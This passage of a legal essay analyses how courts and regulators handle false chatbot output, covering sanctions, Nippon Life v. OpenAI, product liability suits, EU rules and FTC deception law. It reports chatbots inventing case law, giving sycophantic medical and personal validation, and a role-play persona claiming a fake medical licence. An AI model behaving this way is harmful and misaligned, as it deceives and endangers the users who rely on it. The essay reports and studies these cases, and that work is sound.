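The second kind of error is common. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones, and Castel noted that almost none of the real decisions in the brief supported the points the lawyers cited them for. But citing an invented case is much easier to punish, because a judge can establish in a few minutes that the case does not exist, whereas lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a real case means.

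In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), the Sixth Circuit counted only clear fakes and misrepresentations, and remarked that it would have found "far more misstatements" if it had included the doubtful ones. Some courts have broader written standards. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* treats a legal proposition as fabricated if it has no reasonable relation to the case cited for it. In practice, though, a lawyer who confirms that every case exists and every quotation is genuine has removed most of the risk. Sanctions could therefore largely eliminate invented cases from court filings without making models any less likely to misstate real ones.

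A sanctioned lawyer could try to recover the money from the chatbot's developer by suing for negligent misrepresentation. The lawyer would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, but the court that imposed the sanction would already have found that it was unreasonable, because lawyers have a duty to check their citations.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

An opponent who has had to answer a chatbot's legal arguments does not face that problem. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 over the help ChatGPT gave a former claimant, Graciela Dela Torre. The complaint gives Nippon Life's version of events (Nippon Life, 2026).

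Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she merely had "second thoughts" about the settlement.

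She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit and, with ChatGPT's help, filed dozens more motions and requests. One cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina, but no court had issued such a decision. The complaint includes a conversation in which ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it knew the case, then summarised it.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement, helping her misuse court procedure and practising law without a licence. It does not claim negligent misrepresentation, which would be hard to prove because Nippon never believed the answers ChatGPT gave her.

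OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. RTÉ quotes the company's argument that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. According to Kalish, the company added that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require.

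Nippon replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that the company showed it in how it trained the model. It also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company, because the report described the agents as knowing facts and acting deliberately. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent, since it promotes ChatGPT as a capable legal assistant and then describes it as a mere word predictor. I think this criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because a program can draft a useful motion without intending anyone to break a contract.

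Nippon's claim about practising law may have a more practical problem. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious one to use. Nippon instead relied on an older law, originally written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

If Nippon wins, OpenAI will have a reason to make ChatGPT refuse legal work. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* identifies the lack of a refusal mechanism as the design defect in the case. Changing the terms of use is easier, and Nippon notes that OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it prohibited users from seeking tailored legal advice.

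Neither response would make ChatGPT's legal answers more accurate. If Nippon's account is right, the falsehood that did the most harm was the answer about gaslighting, which may have been sycophantic. Yet the complaint treats that answer mainly as encouragement to break a contract, which could be unlawful even if the answer were true. The claim about practising law without a licence would be just as strong if *Carr v. Gateway* had been a real case.

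## False advice that leads to injury

Someone who is physically harmed by following a chatbot's false advice can sue for negligence or product liability. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, while strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. American law is also stricter about careless words when they lead to bodily harm. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably acts on it. Even so, publishers of dangerously wrong books have nearly always escaped liability.

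### The mushroom guide

Two mushroom enthusiasts bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and relied on it to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. In 1988 they ate some they had picked and fell critically ill. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California law and rejected all their claims.

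The court reasoned that a book consists of a physical object and the ideas in it, and that product liability covers only the object. Its main concern was that authors who had to pay for every harmful error, even after taking all possible care, might stop sharing what they knew, whereas a tyre manufacturer can treat the cost of accidents as part of doing business. The readers suggested limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the court replied that it could not draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live a good life.

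The negligence claim failed because publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate. They also have no duty to warn readers, since they would have to investigate to know what to warn about. The Ninth Circuit listed similar decisions involving a nursing student who tried a constipation remedy from a textbook, a reader who died after following a diet book, and people injured in an explosion while following a metalworking manual. It noted an exception for publishers who voluntarily take on the duty to investigate, as *Good Housekeeping* did when it examined a product and gave it a seal of guarantee.

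The readers' best comparison was between the mushroom guide and aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a California court treated a chart as a product when it left out the highest ground near a landing site. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

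Only some of this reasoning helps an AI developer. The publisher could point out that someone else wrote the book, but a developer's own system composes a chatbot's answers. The concern about discouraging speech applies better to chatbots, if their answers count as ideas and expression. The ruling is also a federal court's interpretation of California law, so it does not bind the California state courts, where many injury claims against OpenAI are pending.

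### Product, service or speech

How a court classifies a chatbot affects what a claimant has to prove. If the chatbot is a product, strict liability is available. If it is a service, like a consultation with a doctor, the claimant normally has to prove carelessness. If its answers are protected speech, the First Amendment may limit or defeat either claim.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, had long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app and then killed himself. She alleged, among other things, that characters falsely insisted they were real people and that some had labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed. The companies had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which courts have protected as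 speech, but Conway thought they had not explained the similarity.

On product liability, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her claims about ideas or expressions. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

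Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is especially strong for false advice. Suppose a chatbot misidentifies a photographed death cap as an edible mushroom. Its answer is expression, but the developer's decision to let it identify mushrooms is design. A plaintiff's lawyer can describe almost any dangerous answer either way, and after *Garcia* has good reason to describe it as a design defect.

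Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, based on allegations that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped integrate it into the app. If other courts agree, an injured person could sue the developer of a model even when a different company deployed it. Goldman worries that this would discourage developers from letting other companies build on their models.

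*Garcia* is a preliminary decision by one trial judge. Judge Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that the case then settled along with others in four states. No appeal court therefore reviewed the ruling.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, so one judge manages them together. The title of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is only a label and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service".

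At least one of the twelve suits alleges that ChatGPT gave false information about itself. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human and then carried on the conversation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports on a newer suit, which alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, to a student who died of an overdose that day. According to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*, his family's lawyers attribute the bad advice to defective design.

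### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. (The similarity to the mushroom case's name is a coincidence.) The allegations in his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), remain unproven.

Winters had chronic bowel and prostate problems, and in 2024 he began asking ChatGPT about them. On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy that he had to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and thought he was stable. He had more dizziness and spent most of his time in a recliner, and ChatGPT encouraged him to stay there. It told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something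 dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, doctors found massive blood clots in both his lungs. They attributed the clots to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not appear to have dysautonomia.

**Defect.** California has two tests for a defective design, and Winters relies on both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. His complaint is weak on this point because it says consumers expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, which is a different problem from his. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. This could spare Winters the difficulty Mark Walters had in his defamation suit, where Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer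 would have done.

The defects Winters lists include sycophancy, a human-like manner, the memory feature and prompts that kept him talking. He therefore treats sycophancy itself as a legal wrong, whereas most other claims would cover only the false statements it produced. As evidence, he quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model he used, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was explaining an update it withdrew in late April 2025, more than a month before the sermon, so Winters will need evidence about the versions he used in June and July.

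He argues that a safer design was available because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce song lyrics and could have ended a dangerous medical conversation in the same way. But recognising a request for lyrics is much easier than recognising an emergency in months of questions from a man with a chronic illness.

ChatGPT always displayed a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. When Winters asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, it also advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as he used ChatGPT more, and eventually disappeared. His own excerpts suggest they didn't disappear entirely, since ChatGPT still mentioned a neurologist and "a skilled provider" in June 2025. OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly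 killed him*, and a jury might ask why the warnings in the product were less plain.

To prove causation, Winters has to show both that staying still caused the clots and that he would have behaved differently without the advice. His doctors support the first point, but they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, he already had clots when ChatGPT told him to rest, and his better argument is that it delayed the diagnosis, since a correct answer in June might have sent him to a hospital in time. On the second point, OpenAI can reply that dizziness had already confined him to the recliner and that an emergency crew had reassured him. But he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he did not need medical help, which suggests he would have sought it if ChatGPT had told him to.

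Winters told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. OpenAI can argue that his reliance on ChatGPT was unreasonable, and that a man who ignored those people would also have ignored an on-screen warning. Winters answers that ChatGPT gave him the reasons to ignore them. It praised him for choosing a "physiologically sound path to recovery" that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand.

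In California, a claimant's own fault reduces the damages but doesn't defeat the claim. If a jury valued Winters's losses at $1 million and found him 40% responsible, he would receive $600,000. Florida generally bars claimants who are more than half to blame. North Carolina usually bars anyone whose own negligence contributed to the injury, and it doesn't allow strict product liability. Winters lives in Florida and most recently served a church in North Carolina, and his complaint doesn't specify where he fell ill. The choice of law could therefore decide the case.

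Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. As in Nippon Life's suit over legal advice, this claim would not require the advice to be false. One of the two statutes he cites, which bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional, took effect in January 2026, about six months after his injury.

Besides damages, he wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to suspend ChatGPT Health, the company's newer medical product, until independent auditors find it safe. Refusals would block true medical answers as well as false ones. To show that the danger continues, Tech Justice Law cites a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 medical scenarios under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the emergencies. The study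 cannot prove that an older model was defective, but a developer that has seen such results will find it harder to argue in future cases that it could not have known of the danger.

### The European product liability directive

In the European Union, Article 4 of Directive 2024/2853 includes software in the definition of a product. The preamble specifies that this covers AI systems and that their developers count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was a software update.

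The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several rules make this easier to prove:

- Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case.
- Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence.
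- The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence would hardly cover hallucination, because developers have known about it for years.

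A disclaimer offers less protection under these rules than in the American defamation cases. Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding liability by contract, and according to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. Someone in Winters's position could still lose part of his compensation in Europe, because Article 13 allows courts to reduce it when the injured person was also at fault.

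The biggest uncertainty for false advice is a sentence in the preamble stating that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This follows *VI v Krone*, a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the paper it was printed on.

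A chatbot's medical advice is probably better seen as the software's behaviour than as information. A chatbot's purpose is to produce suitable answers, while a newspaper works properly as a newspaper whatever its health column contains. But the directive does not expressly resolve the point, so a developer could still argue that the advice is information, like the column, and the Court of Justice may have to decide.

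The directive also covers only certain losses. Article 6 lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. An injured person can recover earnings lost because of the injury. Damage to reputation is not on the list, so the directive would not help the publishers in the Munich case. The preamble excludes pure economic loss, such as the amount Jake Moffatt overpaid for his flights. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

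### Bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The closest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, allow federal suits over defective design and inadequate warnings, and restrict contract terms that limit liability. A claimant like Winters would no longer have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

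Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors when licensed professionals use their systems to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work. A doctor who relied on a false answer would then be responsible for it, much as lawyers are when they file invented citations. The protection would not have covered Winters's conversations, because he used ChatGPT himself.

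The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule suits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a chatbot that misleads its own user. A user who follows false medical advice isn't a third party, and it is doubtful whether an answer counts as an action against anyone.

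For now, most of the law on such injuries comes from the states. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that others, including the user, were at fault.

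## Deception rules that need no proof of loss

A regulator can act on a falsehood before it causes any loss. By contrast, Jake Moffatt had overpaid for two flights before he complained to the tribunal, and Scott Winters had blood clots in both lungs before he sued OpenAI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and licensing boards pursue people who pose as doctors. These rules can reach the companies that build and sell chatbots, unlike court sanctions, which also need no victim.

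### The FTC's test

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that is material to their decisions about a product. The American advertisers' association, ANA (2025), notes that the FTC does not have to prove actual injury. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that implied claims and half-truths count, that misleading a small share of consumers can be enough, and that the company's motive is irrelevant.

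The FTC's case against Workado shows how little evidence of harm a deception case requires. Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Accuracy is the main reason to buy such a program, so the claim was clearly material. The FTC did not have to find a writer whose work the program had wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

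The materiality requirement excludes many chatbot falsehoods. If a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, the error will rarely affect anyone's decision about a product. Omissions are also harder to challenge as deceptive when the company has said nothing on the subject. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC treated the company's silence about the hazard as unfair, not deceptive. To prove unfairness in such cases, the FTC must show that the practice caused substantial injury or was likely to.

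The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It usually negotiates an order about the company's future conduct instead. A company that breaks the order can face a civil penalty, which in 2025 was up to $53,088 per violation.

### Standing after *TransUnion*

Private claimants in federal court must show standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking damages must have suffered concrete harm, even if Congress has created a right to sue over the violation itself.

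TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as potential terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains that the company had passed on misleading reports about only 1,853 of them. Those 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action*, but the other 6,332 did not. The Supreme Court compared the latter group to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer.

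A person who discovers that a chatbot would call him a terrorist, but cannot show that anyone else has received that answer, probably lacks standing to sue in federal court, as 6,332 class members did in TransUnion v. Ramirez. So does a user who recognizes a false answer and loses nothing by it. A subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false claim about its accuracy has lost money and should have standing. State courts can set their own standing rules, and a government agency does not need a personal injury to enforce the law.

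### Company claims and chatbot output

A regulator may object to what a company said about its AI or to what the AI said. The table sorts some prominent American actions by this distinction.

| Action | Words at issue | Whose words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces, 2024 | Severe hallucination rate below 0.001% | The company's | Five-year agreement, no fine |
| FTC and Rytr, 2024 | Product reviews with made-up details | The AI's | FTC cancelled its own order, December 2025 |
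| FTC and DoNotPay, 2025 | "Robot lawyer" can replace a human one | The company's | $193,000 |
| FTC and Workado, 2025 | 98% accuracy | The company's | Limits on future claims |
| FTC, Cox Media Group and two other firms, 2026 | "Active Listening" marketing service uses AI | The companies' | $930,000 in total |
| Kentucky and Character.AI, 2026 | Encouragement of self-harm | The AI's | Lawsuit |
| Pennsylvania and Character.AI, 2026 | A character is a licensed psychiatrist | The AI's | Lawsuit |

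Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting patient summaries, advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the software was less accurate than advertised. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A rate this low is very hard to verify. If the rate counts errors per summary, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

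Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid none. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its stated hallucination rate was accurate, but it agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures in its advertising. The state can end the agreement after one year.

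DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work. DoNotPay had to make a payment and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which it said had deceived their customers about an AI marketing service.

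DoNotPay may compare its product to a real lawyer again once it has the evidence, and the FTC's final order against Workado also allows accuracy claims that the company can support. Neither order requires a better product, so either company could comply by making more modest claims. But a company that wants to advertise its accuracy now has a reason to measure it first.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) also describes the FTC's earlier work on AI as mostly about claims of capability. The legal test makes this focus likely, because advertisements are meant to influence purchases and so their materiality is easy to show. Every customer also sees the same words in an advertisement, while a chatbot's answer may concern any subject and may never appear again.

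The FTC's case against Rytr was an early exception. Rytr's software wrote customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that they contained specific details users had never supplied. A year later, after a change of administration, the Commission set its order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Every action in the table that has ended and still stands concerns a company's own claims. The newer state lawsuits over what Character.AI's chatbots said could change that pattern.

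### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would connect a company's claims to its chatbot's output (FTC, 2026). The Commission reasons that companies promise accurate and useful answers when they market AI as a tool for solving problems, and that they break this promise if they secretly steer the system towards some other goal. Spencer Fane's examples include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

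Hallucinations would not violate Section 5 on their own, although a company could still violate it by overstating how rare they are. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's analysis, stresses that the proposal concerns deliberate design choices. The proposal is therefore closer to a rule about honesty than most of the law on chatbot falsehoods. A company would be safer with a model that was often wrong because of technical limits than with one it had secretly trained to withhold information the model could give.

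The FTC treats steering for profit like steering for any other motive, so its reasoning would also cover a travel assistant that secretly favours a sponsor's flights. The company could comply by disclosing the steering prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what the FTC calls steering, because it is editing. It notes that in 2004 the FTC declined to pursue Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because doing so would have required the government to evaluate the news. It also objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. The lack of a deceived consumer matters little when the legal test is only whether people are likely to be misled. The lack of a false advertisement is a better objection, because the theory depends on a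 promise of accuracy, and chatbots usually come with a notice that they make mistakes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) raises similar free-speech concerns, and also objects that the proposal is vague and challenges the FTC's authority to adopt it.

To find that a company steered an answer away from accuracy, the FTC also has to decide what an accurate answer would have been. That is manageable for flight prices but much harder for the political subjects that prompted the proposal. The proposal grew out of a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such laws, and names Colorado's rules on AI discrimination. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the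 same theory to pursue opposite goals.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets Section 5, and courts could disagree. The agency has also begun a broader inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS and ABC, says the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The reports did not identify any specific statements under investigation.

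### Posing as a human or a licensed professional

Some newer laws prohibit particular lies. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a friendship. If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is not. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them of this at least every three hours. The law excludes chatbots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover one like Air Canada's.

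Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, emphasises that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator. They must have suffered an injury, but they can claim $1,000 per violation if their actual damages are lower. New York's law on companion chatbots leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

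AB 489, the California statute on implied medical licences that Winters cites against OpenAI, also covers advertising for AI systems. The professional licensing boards enforce it. These laws are easier to follow than a general duty to be accurate, because a company knows in advance that its chatbot is not a human and has no medical licence.

Pennsylvania brought its case against Character.AI under a much older law. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that deciding whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor".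 When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid medical licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The investigator was not ill, was not deceived and lost nothing, so he would have had no standing to claim damages in federal court. But Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act expressly allows the state to stop unlicensed practice without showing that the practice injured anyone. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

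It is hard to say whether Emilie was lying or playing a part. Character.AI is a role-playing site where users create the characters, and it displays notices that they are fictional. A user who asks for a pretend doctor has little reason to complain about getting one, and the FTC accepts in its proposal that users may ask for fiction. But the investigator asked about a real licence in his own state, and a sincere patient might have good reason to ask the same question. A model could stay in character until a user asks such a question and then drop the role, much as Anthropic requires Claude to do when someone sincerely asks whether it is human.

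White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that characters on five sites besides Character.AI claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licences and gave false licence numbers. On some of these sites, the reporter had to write a character description to get a doctor, so those conversations are weaker evidence of deception.

Another private claimant has, like Winters, used licensing rules against OpenAI over medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes the suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his treatment. Some states have gone beyond banning false credentials and banned AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans block good advice along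 with bad, as would the refusals Winters wants from ChatGPT.

### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "delusional" for output that is false or likely to mislead, including output in which a chatbot seems to be a person. They warned that such output might already violate state law. They asked for independent audits, public reporting of incidents and direct notice to users who had received harmful output, and they asked the companies to reply by 16 January 2026.

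Like Winters's complaint, the letter treats sycophancy as a possible legal wrong in itself. But it was a request, and no company had to comply. Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws the same week.

State lawsuits followed, on a somewhat different theory. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Kentucky had already sued Character.AI under its consumer-protection law for exposing minors to harm. The full text of Kentucky's complaint became public in October. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that the complaint includes a conversation in which a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, and the company has since added safety measures. Telling someone to starve is dangerous, but it is an instruction,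 not a false statement or flattery. Pennsylvania's suit does concern a false statement, but one about a licence, so neither case clearly tests whether a state can penalise a chatbot for agreeing too readily.

### Accuracy in European data protection law

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Anyone whose data a company mishandles can complain to a regulator without proving loss. The regulator can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant seeking compensation must show actual damage, although the damage need not be serious.

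The duty covers only information about identifiable living people. It would apply if a chatbot invented a criminal record for someone, but not if it gave the wrong dose of a medicine. Because the duty refers to purpose, developers could also argue that a language model is meant to produce plausible text, not to store facts about people. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities was not persuaded by a related argument. It thought that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

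The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the rule twice. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also have meant filtering other information about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland.

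The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned an invented crime. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details about his home town and the number and sex of his children. Unlike a defamation claimant, Holmen did not need to show that anyone else had seen the answer.

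By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. Regulators disagree on whether language models store personal data, and Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that they do not. A company may have to retrain its model if noyb is right, but if Hamburg is right it has to correct only what its chatbot says, and a filter may be enough. Neither complaint appears to have produced a decision.

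The largest data protection fine over a chatbot, €15 million against OpenAI in December 2024, did not settle the question either. Italy's data protection authority mainly found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach, trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis, told people too little about this and lacked age checks. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Mills notes that the same authority's €5 million fine over the companion chatbot Replika also rested partly on inadequate age checks.

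In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case without a fine around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek promised to make its warnings more prominent and easier to understand.

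## Dishonesty that no legal claim reaches

Regulators can act before anyone has lost money, but only if somebody has broken a rule. Much of what AI researchers would call dishonest breaks no rule and causes too little loss to justify a lawsuit. The easiest way to find these gaps is to take awkward cases and identify which element of a legal claim each one fails to meet.

### Flattery of a poor business plan

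On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update "aimed to please the user", including by validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

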